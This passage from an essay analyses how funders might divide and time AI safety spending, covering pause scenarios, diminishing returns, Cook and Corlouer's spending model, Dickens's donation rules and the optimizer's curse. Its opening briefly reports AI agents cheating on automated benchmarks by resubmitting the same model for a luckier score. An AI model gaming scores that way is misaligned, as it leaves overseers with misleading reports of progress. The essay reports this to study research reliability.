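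The experiment provides little evidence about slow theoretical work, because the agents got a score within about an hour of having an idea. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because benchmarks for them existed. They warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that without benchmarks the agents have no score to improve. No benchmark measures whether a definition of agency is the right one. Even with automatic scoring, the researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance.

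*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why the missing score matters. It separates crisp tasks, where experts can reliably check the answer, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Proving a mathematical result is a crisp task, while deciding which research directions deserve resources is a fuzzy one, and people's judgment about it is often systematically wrong. AI systems trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, and they can produce research faster than anyone can review it. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in alignment may be discovered only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

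Agent foundations contains both easily checked tasks and fuzzy ones. An AI system can try to prove a precise conjecture, and people can check the proof, but deciding whether the conjecture captures anything important about real AI systems is fuzzy. An unfinished theory should therefore be much easier to hand over to AI systems, and so more useful on short timelines, if it leaves precise open problems rather than puzzles about what the question is. Early work could also train people who can tell when an AI system's answer misses the point, which might be worth more than the theory itself.

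### Why the moment of a slowdown matters

If AI systems can do some alignment research, the amount of research a slowdown produces depends on how capable those systems are when the slowdown starts. The rough draft of an alignment roadmap that accompanies AI 2040 applies this argument to Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. The company can use that lead only once. If it waits, AI speeds up safety research more, and researchers can study more powerful systems. The roadmap therefore recommends pausing by default when AI systems become capable enough to take over both AI development and safety research. Waiting even longer would probably add little, because people would have to slow the research down to a pace they could follow. The recommendation assumes that the risk before this point is fairly low. A company with a much larger lead could add an earlier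 pause.

Bostrom reaches a similar recommendation from a model with a different goal. He asks which launch date gives the people alive today the most expected years of good life, so every year of waiting has a cost in deaths from disease and old age. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress until the dangerous system exists, and then goes through four stages:

1. Very fast progress for weeks or months, because researchers can finally work on the real system.
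2. Fast progress for about a year, with help from advanced AI.
3. Moderate progress for perhaps several years, as the easier problems run out.
4. Very slow progress on fundamental questions, with no end date.

For many levels of risk, the best policy in this model is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases the best policy even includes speeding up early development to reach the productive stages sooner. Bostrom also warns that people who see an early pause as pointless may be less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

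The agreement between Bostrom and the roadmap is weaker evidence than it looks, because both assume that safety research goes fastest once very capable systems exist. Bostrom chose his rates of progress to illustrate that idea. His preference for short pauses also depends on counting only existing people. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept a longer wait for the same reduction in risk.

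The order of the four stages is useful for dividing a research budget. Evaluations and much of interpretability belong in the first two stages, where access to the real system helps most. Agent foundations seems to belong in the fourth, which a pause of only months would not reach.

AI labour adds to this difference. Suppose AI can do a share *a* of an agenda's work and does it *k* times as fast as people, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole agenda then speeds up by

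**1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)**

The table compares two one-year slowdowns, one starting when AI works 1.5 times as fast as people and the other when it works 5 times as fast. In both, AI can do 90% of the work on evaluations but only 50% of the work on theory, because so much of the theory depends on judgments that people can't hand over. These shares are invented.

| Agenda | Early slowdown (k = 1.5) | Late slowdown (k = 5) | Gain from waiting |
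|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 1.4 years of progress | 3.6 years of progress | 2.5 times |
| Theory | 1.2 years of progress | 1.7 years of progress | 1.4 times |

Waiting helps both agendas, but it helps evaluations far more. For theory, the length of the slowdown matters more than its timing. At the early rate, a ten-year pause would give twelve years of progress, enough to finish a theory that needs eight, while a late slowdown of one year would give less than two. A model with a single column for "slowdown" would assign theory the same payoff in both cases.

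## Turning payoffs into a budget and a spending schedule

Once a funder has a payoff for every agenda in every scenario, the formula ranks the agendas. In the invented example, safeguards comes first (0.845), followed by interpretability (0.640) and theory (0.555). The funder can't decide from these totals alone how to divide $10 million among the three, or whether to spend it this year. Both decisions depend on how fast returns fall as spending rises.

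### From an order to shares

The ranking determines the budget only if each dollar spent on an agenda does as much good as the one before it. In that case, safeguards would do more good per dollar than the other agendas at any level of spending, and the whole budget should go to them.

If returns diminish, the best division is one where the next dollar does equal good in every agenda. Otherwise the funder could gain by moving a dollar from one to another. Let x be the spending on an agenda, and suppose the next dollar there is worth EV × x^(−h). The number h is the rate at which returns diminish. At h = 1, doubling the spending halves the value of the next dollar, which is the logarithmic model from the comparison of short and long timelines. Setting the next dollar's value to the same level μ everywhere gives

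**EV(i) × x(i)^(−h) = μ, so x(i) = (EV(i) / μ)^(1/h)**

Since μ is the same for all agendas, each agenda's share of the budget is proportional to its expected value raised to the power 1/h. With logarithmic returns the power is 1, so the shares are proportional to the expected values themselves. The three totals add up to 2.040, so safeguards get 0.845 / 2.040, or 41%.

| Rate at which returns diminish | Safeguards | Interpretability | Theory |
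|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0 (constant returns) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| h = 0.2 | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| h = 0.7 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| h = 1 (logarithmic) | 41% | 31% | 27% |
| h = 2 | 37% | 32% | 30% |

With logarithmic returns, the exact shares matter little when the expected values are this close. An equal split would do as much good as an optimal split of a budget 1.6% smaller. The choice of h matters much more, at least at low values, and funders rarely have evidence about it.

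The rule also assumes that each payoff is the value of an extra dollar when all agendas have equal funding. If the modeller estimated the payoffs at today's unequal funding levels, and returns are logarithmic, the modeller needs to multiply each payoff by the agenda's current funding before applying the rule.

The resulting shares are targets for the whole field, so a single funder's grants may differ greatly from them. Suppose other donors have already given $60 million to safeguards, $20 million to interpretability and $10 million to theory, and a new funder has $10 million to give. Under logarithmic returns, the new funder should give about $8.6 million to theory, $1.4 million to interpretability and nothing to safeguards, even though safeguards rank first.

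### When period weights are a budget

Levin's DIAL distribution gives 44% to the period before 2029. It has the form of the logarithmic rule, because each period's share is proportional to its weight. It is the best budget if returns are logarithmic and work aimed at one period is useless in the others.

Transfer changes the answer quickly. Suppose work aimed at the early period keeps a share τ of its value later, while work aimed at later periods does nothing for the early one. Let w be the early period's weight and x its share of the budget. Total value is then

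**w × log(x) + (1 − w) × log(1 − x + τx)**

and the best early share is x = w / (1 − τ), up to a maximum of 100%. With Levin's 44% and no transfer, the early share is 44%. If early work keeps 30% of its value, the share rises to 63%. If it keeps 56% or more, the whole budget should go to work aimed at the early period, although most of the weight lies later. Greenblatt's view that work for short timelines transfers fairly well would therefore push a budget well beyond Levin's percentages, unless some late scenarios need work that early research can't replace, as the theory for a long pause might be.

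### Cook and Corlouer's model

The rules above divide a budget at one moment. A funder with an endowment also has to decide how much to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) treats this as a separate problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means the kind of AI whose arrival decides how things turn out.

They imagine one funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk, about $4 billion in their estimate. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled people and safe models. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, whether through personal connections or policy. Money (M), research (R) and influence (I) are stocks that change from year to year. If *a* is yearly spending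 on research and *b* is yearly spending on influence, the default settings give

**dM/dt = rM − a − b**

**dR/dt = a^0.3 − 0.03R**

**dI/dt = b^0.2 × I^0.3 × c(t) − 0.25I**

The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 on spending cause diminishing returns. With the 0.3 exponent, doubling a year's research budget raises that year's output by only 23%, as shown in the h = 0.7 row of the table. Diminishing returns favour spreading the money over time. In the model's units, $100 million in one year produces 4.0 units of research, while $50 million in each of two years produces 6.5.

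The research and influence equations each end with a decay term. Research goes out of date at 3% a year. Influence decays at 25% a year, so half of it is gone in less than three years, because the companies that listen to the funder may fall behind others. The term I^0.3 makes new influence cheaper for a funder who already has some, since trust and reputation build on themselves. The competition factor c(t) makes influence more expensive as other groups try to sway the same companies. It falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when influence costs fifty times as much as it did at first. The rate of return r starts at 20% a year and gradually falls towards 8.5%.

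Research and influence combine into a single quantity called preparedness. By default the two are imperfect substitutes, so a funder with plenty of research and no influence is poorly prepared. The probability of a good outcome rises with preparedness along the same S-shaped curve that explains the firefighting argument.

The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

**∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt**

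where Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives in year t and p(t) is the probability that it arrives then. This is the scenario formula with one scenario for every year. The last factor is a 2% discount rate for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless, and it makes a success in 2100 worth about a fifth of a success in 2022. Money left over when AGI arrives counts for nothing.

The model can optionally include a "fire alarm", a signal that reveals AGI's exact date shortly before it arrives, so the funder can spend some of the remaining money in that time. The suggested warning time is half a year, a guess at how far a less careful company might trail a leader that was holding back a finished system. The main results don't include the alarm.

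### What the model recommends

The equations have no closed-form solution, so Cook and Corlouer wrote a program that searches numerically for the best schedule, though it may not find it. They ran it for three median AGI arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. Difficulty depends mainly on the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. The table shows the best average yearly spending up to 2030, as a share of the endowment. The figure in brackets is the gain in expected success over spending a constant 4% a year.

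| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

The best schedule spends at least 5% of capital a year in every case, and up to 35% in the most urgent one. Cook and Corlouer put the community's actual rate in 2022 at 3% or less, and concluded that funders were probably spending too slowly. In most cases the best schedule does 5–15% better than keeping the endowment constant by spending only the interest.

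The post's summary gives the gain over the community's rate as 15–50%, but that range is too high, since six of the post's nine cases come out below 15%. Even a 15% gain is useful, though, because it is worth roughly as much as a third more starting money. In the same post, 50% more starting money raises expected success by 22%, and 10% more raises it by 5%.

In the table, a harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030, because there is no time to save, but slower spending if AGI is likely around 2050. In the 2050 case, the funder starts on the flat part of the S-curve, where a little more preparedness achieves almost nothing, so it does better to let the money grow until it can pay for enough work to reach the steep part.

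The model mostly supports spending according to the timelines the funder believes in. Someone who expects AGI soon should only occasionally save for the chance that it comes late. The case for saving is clearest when the odds of success are very poor now but good after a few decades of preparation, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or matters little. Even for a funder whose median AGI date is 2050, it can be best to spend fast now if influence is essential and will soon be too expensive to buy.

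In each of the nine cases, about half the money goes to research and half to influence. If the two were perfect substitutes, nearly all of it should go to research, which decays more slowly. The model has a single stock of research, so it can't be used to divide the research half among evaluations, interpretability and theory. A funder would need the share rules for that, with payoffs that change over time.

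### Readers' objections

Readers of the post raised several problems, and some of them weaken the headline advice.

A reader asked why the program used a single best guess for each input instead of a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for all the inputs at once. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more. He added a Monte Carlo simulation in November 2022, after the reader's comment. The best fixed rate was 4–6% of capital a year, and the best schedule with one change of rate was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and considered the results preliminary. They support spending more than 3%, but they are far below the 20–35% that the main model gives for short timelines. A schedule that has to work under many sets of guesses can't be as extreme as one tuned to a single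 set.

A second objection concerns an alternative version of the model, in which the funder builds general capacity, such as skills, trust and people, then "crunches" by turning it into work that helps at once but soon goes out of date. In every case, the heaviest crunching began after the most likely year for AGI, which one reader found so counterintuitive that it might count against the whole model. The post attributes the result to its assumption that the community grows faster than AGI's probability falls after the peak. Suppose capacity grows by 20% a year and arrival becomes 5% less likely each year after the peak. A unit of capacity held for a year becomes 1.2 units, but the year in which it is used matters 0.95 times as much. The product is 1.14, so waiting is better. If capacity grew by only 3%, the product would be 0.98 and the funder should crunch earlier. The result is therefore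 consistent with the assumptions, and the weak point is the assumption that a movement will keep growing by 20% a year for decades.

A third reader checked the equations and found errors that he thought were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. His main example was the model's treatment of the fire alarm, which uses an exponent of 0.3 for research spending before the alarm and 0.05 after it. Because the exponents differ, the comparison depends on the unit of money. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, a billion dollars produces 5.6 times as much research per year before the alarm as after it. If spending is measured in single dollars, the ratio is 178. Cook accepted this and planned to use the same exponent with a multiplier in future. He replied that the error didn't affect the main results because they didn't include an alarm. It does cast doubt on the post's estimate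 that a short alarm would raise expected success by 36% and a long one by 56%.

The same reader questioned the assumption of a single funder. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, which makes the problem a game and much harder to solve. Cook thought one big actor was a close enough approximation, because AI safety donors share a goal.

Another reader suspected that much faster spending would do harm, for instance by giving the community a reputation for waste. The equations can't represent this harm because they assume every extra dollar adds at least a little research or influence.

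### Dickens's simpler model

A year earlier, Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, had built a smaller model to examine whether shorter timelines should make donors spend faster. In the model, donors choose once every ten years how much of their capital to spend on safety research. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives, and otherwise everyone dies. The amount of research required and the arrival date are both uncertain, so each follows a log-normal distribution, which allows for values several times larger than the median. If humanity survives, donors benefit from whatever money they have left.

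Shorter timelines did call for faster spending:

- With a median of 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year.
- With a median a century away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that.
- With a median only ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI hasn't come.

This result agrees with the later model in direction but not in level. For a median timeline of eight years, the later model's best spending rate is 25–35% a year. Much of the gap comes from the value assigned to leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value, and donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. The commenter William Kiely argued that the draft was closer to the truth, because a small difference in leftover capital is trivial compared with the difference between survival and extinction.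 Dickens replied that he had no firm view of life after AGI. He preferred the later version because it reached the same conclusion under a less favourable assumption.

Dickens also tried the model on labour, at another commenter's suggestion. In the model, if recruiting expands the workforce by 20% a year and AGI's median date is 2050, everyone should recruit until 2050, after which about 30% of the workforce should do research each decade. A field that grows by 20% a year for 29 years becomes about 200 times larger, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's expectation that a movement's growth levels off. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly.

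### Which of the 2022 inputs are out of date

Both models are now out of date, and the later one became so quickly. Its $4 billion figure was based on an estimated $32.3 billion in the wider community, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His company FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than a month after the post came out, and more than half of that wealth disappeared. The 20% growth rate relied on the same total. Without FTX, the community's money would have grown by only about 6% a year since 2015. In the model, lower growth reduces the best spending rate, though not below the 3% that the community was estimated to be spending in 2022.

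Timeline forecasts have also changed. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters put the median date for AGI at 2040, with a 25% chance that it would arrive before 2030. The model's short case, with a median of 2030, now matches Kokotajlo's median, and its middle case is close to Ord's. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook 2022) uses the same model to estimate the value of knowing which of these cases is right.

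Two of Cook and Corlouer's assumptions have also become harder to defend. Their model leaves out research funded by others, an omission they considered its biggest weakness. It also treats AI progress and safety research as independent, but AI agents can now find fixes for known alignment problems.

The original model has no slowdown either, since nothing the funder does changes AGI's date. The original paper suggests letting influence push the date back, but argues that funders have too little power to delay AGI for this to change the result much, especially if it arrives early. Very fast spending would also work badly in a slowdown. A funder who spends 30% a year while the rest grows by 8.5% has about a third of the money left after four years, and a ninth after eight. If a ten-year pause began then, little would remain for the slow theoretical work that is most valuable in a pause.

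*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) gives a rule for spreading donations over time. A donor who knew that advanced AI would come in t years would give 1/t of the starting money each year. A donor who is unsure divides the money among the possible dates by probability and spreads each portion evenly over the years up to its date, so the share for year T is the sum of p(t)/t over all dates from T onwards. If the date is equally likely to be five or ten years away, the donor gives 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. Dickens applied the rule to his own donations with a median timeline of seven years, and it came to about 20% in the first year and less each year after.

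If there is an 82% chance that AI arrives in five years and an 18% chance that a pause delays it to fifteen, the rule spends 17.6% of the budget a year for the first five years and 1.2% a year for the next ten. The pause gets 12% of the money, although it would last twice as long as the five years before it. The rule spreads money evenly over the years of each possible future and gives no extra weight to futures where the work would achieve more, so a funder who expects a high payoff from theory during a pause would want to hold back more.

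### Whether money still matters once AI arrives

The 2022 model and Dickens's 2026 rule share the assumption that money is worthless after AGI. MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson challenged it in a 2026 Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI workers could relieve the staff shortages that limit how fast organisations grow. They also think a philanthropist who takes advanced AI seriously should expect investments to grow ten- to a hundredfold.

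Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill has a large donor giving about 5% of their budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30–50% instead. The main reason is that future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as the saver's. Someone who gives $1 billion now might account for half of all giving this year. If they waited until their money and everyone else's had grown tenfold, their $10 billion would be 1% of the $1 trillion given that year. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of all giving, waiting would make the donation fifty times less effective.

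That argument assumes that late money meets the same diminishing returns as early money. MacAskill rejects this assumption because AI labour could create far more to spend money on. The 2022 model had set returns to research spending after the fire alarm close to zero, on the view that only a few people inside a secure laboratory could still do useful work. If AI systems can do that work, the returns are higher and saving makes more sense. MacAskill's worry about saving is that good philanthropy may depend on learning from experience, which takes calendar time however much AI labour is available. He also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

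A donor's values also affect when to spend. In the comments, Carol N attributes part of the disagreement to MacAskill's view that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. Forethought's estimates of K reflect the same view. A donor who holds it may prefer to save money for when people decide what the future will look like, while a donor who mainly wants to avert takeover has a stronger reason to spend before dangerous systems exist.

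## How far the answer depends on the inputs

Near-term safeguards come first in the invented example because a pause of years has only a 15% chance of happening and theory has a payoff of only 3.0 if it does. In practice, there is little evidence for either kind of number. The AI 2040 scenario puts the chance of a deal like Plan A at 5–20%, and nobody has measured what theory would achieve during one. A funder who can't estimate these numbers precisely can still calculate how much they would have to change to alter the choice.

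### Where theory overtakes safeguards

Let q be the probability of a pause of years. When q rises, the other two probabilities have to fall, and the simplest assumption is that they keep their original proportion of 60 to 25. If no long pause happens, the chance of no slowdown is then 70.6% and the chance of a slowdown of months is 29.4%. Safeguards are worth 0.706 × 1.0 + 0.294 × 0.8, or 0.941, in that case, and theory is worth 0.706 × 0.05 + 0.294 × 0.3, or 0.124. In a long pause they are worth 0.3 and 3.0. The totals are therefore

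**Safeguards = 0.941 × (1 − q) + 0.3q**

**Theory = 0.124 × (1 − q) + 3.0q**

and they are equal when

**q = (0.941 − 0.124) / [(0.941 − 0.124) + (3.0 − 0.3)] = 0.817 / 3.517 = 23%**

The numerator is how much better safeguards do than theory without a long pause, and the other term in the denominator is how much better theory does than safeguards with one. Interpretability doesn't lead at any value of q, because theory overtakes it at q = 18%, when safeguards are still ahead of both.

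The assumption about proportions hardly affects the break-even point. If all the extra probability comes out of the no-slowdown scenario, the break-even point stays at 23%. If all of it comes out of the months-long slowdown scenario, the break-even point is 24%.

Theory's payoff matters much more. Doubling it from 3.0 to 6.0 lowers the break-even probability to about 13%, below the example's 15%, so theory would have the higher expected value, 1.005 to 0.845. To break even, theory would need a payoff of 3.6 at a probability of 20%, the top of AI 2040's range, and 15.8 at 5%, the bottom.

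Nesov's argument about handing unfinished research to AI systems implies that theory is more useful without a slowdown, which also lowers the break-even probability. If theory's payoff with no slowdown were 0.3 instead of 0.05, the break-even probability would fall from 23% to 19%.

If returns are constant, the budget jumps from one agenda to the other at the threshold. A funder who believes in a 23% chance of a pause gives everything to safeguards, and one who believes in 24% gives everything to theory. Under logarithmic returns, where each agenda's share is proportional to its total, the same change barely shows:

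| Chance of a pause of years | Safeguards' total | Interpretability's total | Theory's total | Shares with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.909 | 0.598 | 0.267 | 51%, 34%, 15% |
| 15% | 0.845 | 0.640 | 0.555 | 41%, 31%, 27% |
| 20% | 0.813 | 0.661 | 0.699 | 37%, 30%, 32% |
| 25% | 0.781 | 0.682 | 0.843 | 34%, 30%, 37% |
| 40% | 0.685 | 0.746 | 1.274 | 25%, 28%, 47% |

In the middle of the table, theory's share rises by about one percentage point for each percentage point added to the probability of a pause. Interpretability's share stays around 30% throughout, so someone who funds only interpretability could ignore forecasts of a pause almost entirely.

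Even with constant returns, a mistake near the threshold loses little expected value. A funder who backs safeguards when the true probability is 25% gets 0.781 instead of 0.843, a loss of 7%. The loss grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, and when the true probability is 40%, the funder loses nearly half of what the better choice would give.

### Rerunning Levin's numbers

Levin's calculation in *Timelines to what?* can be tested in the same way. The table keeps his decision importance for each period and changes only the leverage multipliers for the periods before 2029 and after 2036.

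| Multipliers (early, late) | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 1.5 and 1/1.5 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| 3 and 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 5 and 1/5 | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% |

With the smaller multipliers, the weights are nearly even, and the period after 2036 gets slightly more than the period before 2029. With the larger ones, the early period gets almost ten times as much as the late one. The weights for the two middle periods change by only a few percentage points. Levin's advice to his imagined student holds in every row except the first, but a funder who used the percentages to set a budget would divide the money very differently depending on the row.

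The multiplier might even be below 1 for funders, since Forethought suspects that money does more good on medium timelines than on short ones. If a dollar aimed at the period before 2029 or after 2036 does two-thirds as much good as one aimed at 2029–2036, the early period's weight would be 12%, less than a third of Levin's figure, with the same forecast.

Changing the forecast has a smaller effect than changing the multipliers. Someone who thinks the key decisions will cluster around the arrival of expert-level AI could replace Greenblatt's decision importance with Kokotajlo's distribution by presidential term (28%, 35%, 13% and 24%). With Levin's multipliers, this raises the early weight from 44% to 60%, while moving the multipliers from 1.5 to 5 raised it from 24% to 59%.

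### Which input moves the answer most

Both calculations multiply the scenario probability by the payoff, so raising either by 10% has nearly the same effect. The most important input is therefore the one that could be wrong by the largest factor.

The answer usually depends most on leverage, the payoff within a scenario. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues differed by a factor of about 20 on a single input to leverage, compared with about eight between published forecasts of early AI and 1.2 between Taylor's and MacAskill's values for the future. Forecasts also get checked when their dates arrive, whereas nobody has to find out whether an evaluation team averted twice as much risk as an interpretability team.

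The invented example has nine payoffs, and doubling or halving them one at a time puts a different agenda first in four cases:

- Halving safeguards' payoff with no slowdown cuts its total to 0.545, and interpretability leads with 0.640.
- Doubling interpretability's payoff with no slowdown raises its total to 0.880, just ahead of safeguards.
- Doubling interpretability's payoff in a slowdown of months raises its total to 0.890.
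- Doubling theory's payoff in a pause raises its total to 1.005.

The break-even analysis compares only theory and safeguards, so it may focus too much on theory as the alternative to safeguards. Changing the chance of a pause never makes interpretability the best option, but interpretability easily becomes the best option if the payoff from safeguards has been overestimated. The other five payoffs can double or halve without changing the winner. Theory's payoff with no slowdown is one of these, and even setting it to zero leaves the winner unchanged.

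### What better forecasts are worth

A funder who is unsure about an input can pay to learn more before choosing. The value of information is the expected gain from knowing the input before making the choice. It is zero if every possible value of the input leads to the same choice.

Cook's December 2022 study estimates this value for AI timelines, using the spending model he built with Corlouer. He took two distributions for the arrival of AGI, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one, from Metaculus, with a median of 2039, and used the model to find the best spending schedule for each. He then calculated how much a funder who changed their mind about timelines would gain by switching to the schedule for their new belief, judging both schedules by that belief.

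His summary reports a 40% gain in the chance of success (adjusted for the discount rate) for someone who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and 20% for the opposite move. The rest of the study instead finds the largest gains for people who are wrongly confident in short timelines, because they spend money early that could have grown. The worked examples give gains of 20% and 35% for a funder's capital, and 18% and 45% for a community's capacity. The size of the gain, roughly 20% to 45%, is therefore more reliable than the claim about which mistake is worse.

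Cook found that changing one's credence in short timelines by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, and even a change from 40% to 60% made hardly any difference to the best schedule. Gains were smallest when alignment was easy, because success was then likely on any schedule, and largest when it was hard. He was less confident in these results than in his earlier ones, and expected smaller gains from a version of the model that allowed for uncertainty about its other inputs.

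Cook also used a toy model, which he asked readers to take with a "massive grain of salt", to weigh the time spent on forecasting against its benefits. In the model, a person who spends months thinking about timelines loses that many months of output, then works more effectively until AGI arrives. The lost months are more worthwhile if the person learns that timelines are long, because the improvement lasts for more years.

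In the invented example, the value of perfect information is easy to calculate. If the funder knew which scenario would occur, they would choose safeguards with no slowdown, interpretability in a slowdown of months and theory in a pause:

**0.60 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.15 × 3.0 = 1.30**

Without knowing which scenario is coming, the best choice is worth 0.845, so perfect information adds 0.455, or 54%. Of that gain, 0.405 comes from learning that a long pause is coming. Only 0.05 comes from learning that a slowdown of months is coming, because safeguards do almost as well as interpretability in that scenario.

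This result is consistent with Cook's finding that changes of ten points matter little, even though it implies a much higher value for forecasting. Perfect information moves the chance of a pause from 15% to either 0% or 100%, while a good forecaster might move it to 20%. At 20%, the funder still chooses safeguards, so the forecast adds nothing, but at 25% the funder switches to theory, which adds about 8%.

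Diminishing returns bring the numbers closer to Cook's. With logarithmic returns, the funder splits the money in every case, so a surprise does less damage. Knowing the scenario in advance would do as much good as a 31% larger budget, and knowing that the chance of a pause is 20% rather than 15% would do as much good as a 0.6% larger one.

When the information arrives also matters. A funder will know for certain that a pause has begun once governments announce it, but that may be too late for work with long serial stages. Only early forecasts are useful for such work, and they move probabilities by a few points.

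### Inputs that change together

Every test so far changes one input and holds the others fixed, but inputs can change together. The concern that makes a government more likely to pause AI also makes it more likely to fund alignment research. More people would then be working on theory, so each extra unit of it would do less good.

Suppose that political concern about AI is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, a long pause has a 25% chance, and theory has a payoff of 1.5 in a pause because governments are already funding a great deal of it. If it is low, a pause has a 5% chance and theory has a payoff of 4.5. The average probability is 15% and the average payoff is 3.0, exactly as in the original example, and multiplying the averages gives 0.45. The correct contribution is

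**0.5 × (0.25 × 1.5) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 4.5) = 0.30**

The difference is the covariance of the two inputs, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Here it is −0.15, so theory's total falls from 0.555 to 0.405 even though each input's average value is unchanged.

The scenario formula is still right in this case, but the payoff of 3.0 is wrong. It averages over all the worlds the modeller can imagine, whereas v should be the payoff given that a pause occurs. Five-sixths of the pauses happen in the high-concern world, so the right figure is 0.30 / 0.15, or 2.0. With that payoff, theory overtakes safeguards at 32%, not 23%.

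The correlation could also run the other way. A government worried enough to stop AI development may also be more willing to make companies use what the theorists produce. If that effect outweighed the crowding, so that theory's payoff was 4.5 with high concern and 1.5 with low concern, its payoff given a pause would be 4.0 and the break-even probability 18%. A modeller therefore has to decide whether extra funding or extra willingness matters more. Varying one input at a time would not reveal this choice.

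Timelines are also correlated with other inputs. Forethought points out that if each improvement in AI is harder to achieve, advanced AI will arrive later and improve more slowly once it does. Few forecasters expect a future in which the arrival date moves from 2027 to 2035 but the speed of progress and the size of the field stay the same.

### Why the winning total is probably too high

Even if all the estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate tends to do worse than estimated, because choosing the maximum selects for favourable errors as well as good options. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

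An example from a standard AI textbook, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, shows how large the optimizer's curse can be. Three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty options, the expected disappointment is about 2. O'Brien and colleagues ranked 76 areas of alignment and security research, some based on only a few people's answers, so the top areas have probably benefited from luck.

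Real options differ in value, which helps. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with the gaps measured in standard deviations of the error:

| Gap between options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
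| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 at a gap of 1.0. Under the corrected figures, a funder can choose the best agenda most of the time and still overestimate what it will achieve.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse distorts the estimated value of a decision but need not lead to a bad one. In the post's decision tree, chance selects a situation and the decision-maker then picks the better of two options. Averaging the estimated values of the winning options overstates the value of the tree. The calculation of perfect information has the same structure, with scenarios as the situations and agendas as the options. If the nine payoffs in the invented example were noisy estimates, the figure of 1.30 would therefore be too high. Most of the bias would come from the slowdown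 of months, where safeguards and interpretability have similar payoffs and a small error could change which one looks better.

The bias also affects models fitted to real data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines it in refugee matching, where analysts estimate a policy's benefit from a model built on past data. There is much less data for checking models of alignment research.

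Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a mistake when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with a rough count of its coins. One label, 50, is reliable. The other nine are very unreliable, and the highest of them is 60. Those nine boxes all contain 45 coins, so choosing the one labelled 60 yields five fewer coins than choosing the one labelled 50.

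Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, using Bayes' rule, before ranking the options. If the true values and the errors both follow normal distributions, the adjusted value is

**w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior, where w = σ² / (σ² + ε²)**

Here σ is the spread of the true values and ε is the spread of the errors. Suppose a funder expects a typical agenda to have a total of 0.5, with a σ of 0.2. Suppose also that ε is 0.1 for safeguards and 0.4 for theory, which has no record of practical use. The weight w is then 0.8 for safeguards and 0.2 for theory. In the version of the example where theory's payoff in a pause is 6.0, theory leads safeguards by 1.005 to 0.845 before the adjustment. Afterward, theory falls to 0.601 and safeguards to 0.776, which puts safeguards ahead.

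How much to discount a speculative agenda depends on the ratio of the two spreads. If theoretical agendas actually vary more in value, with a few enormously valuable and most worthless, a high estimate deserves more trust. Raising σ to 0.4 for theory increases its adjusted total to 0.753, close to that of safeguards.

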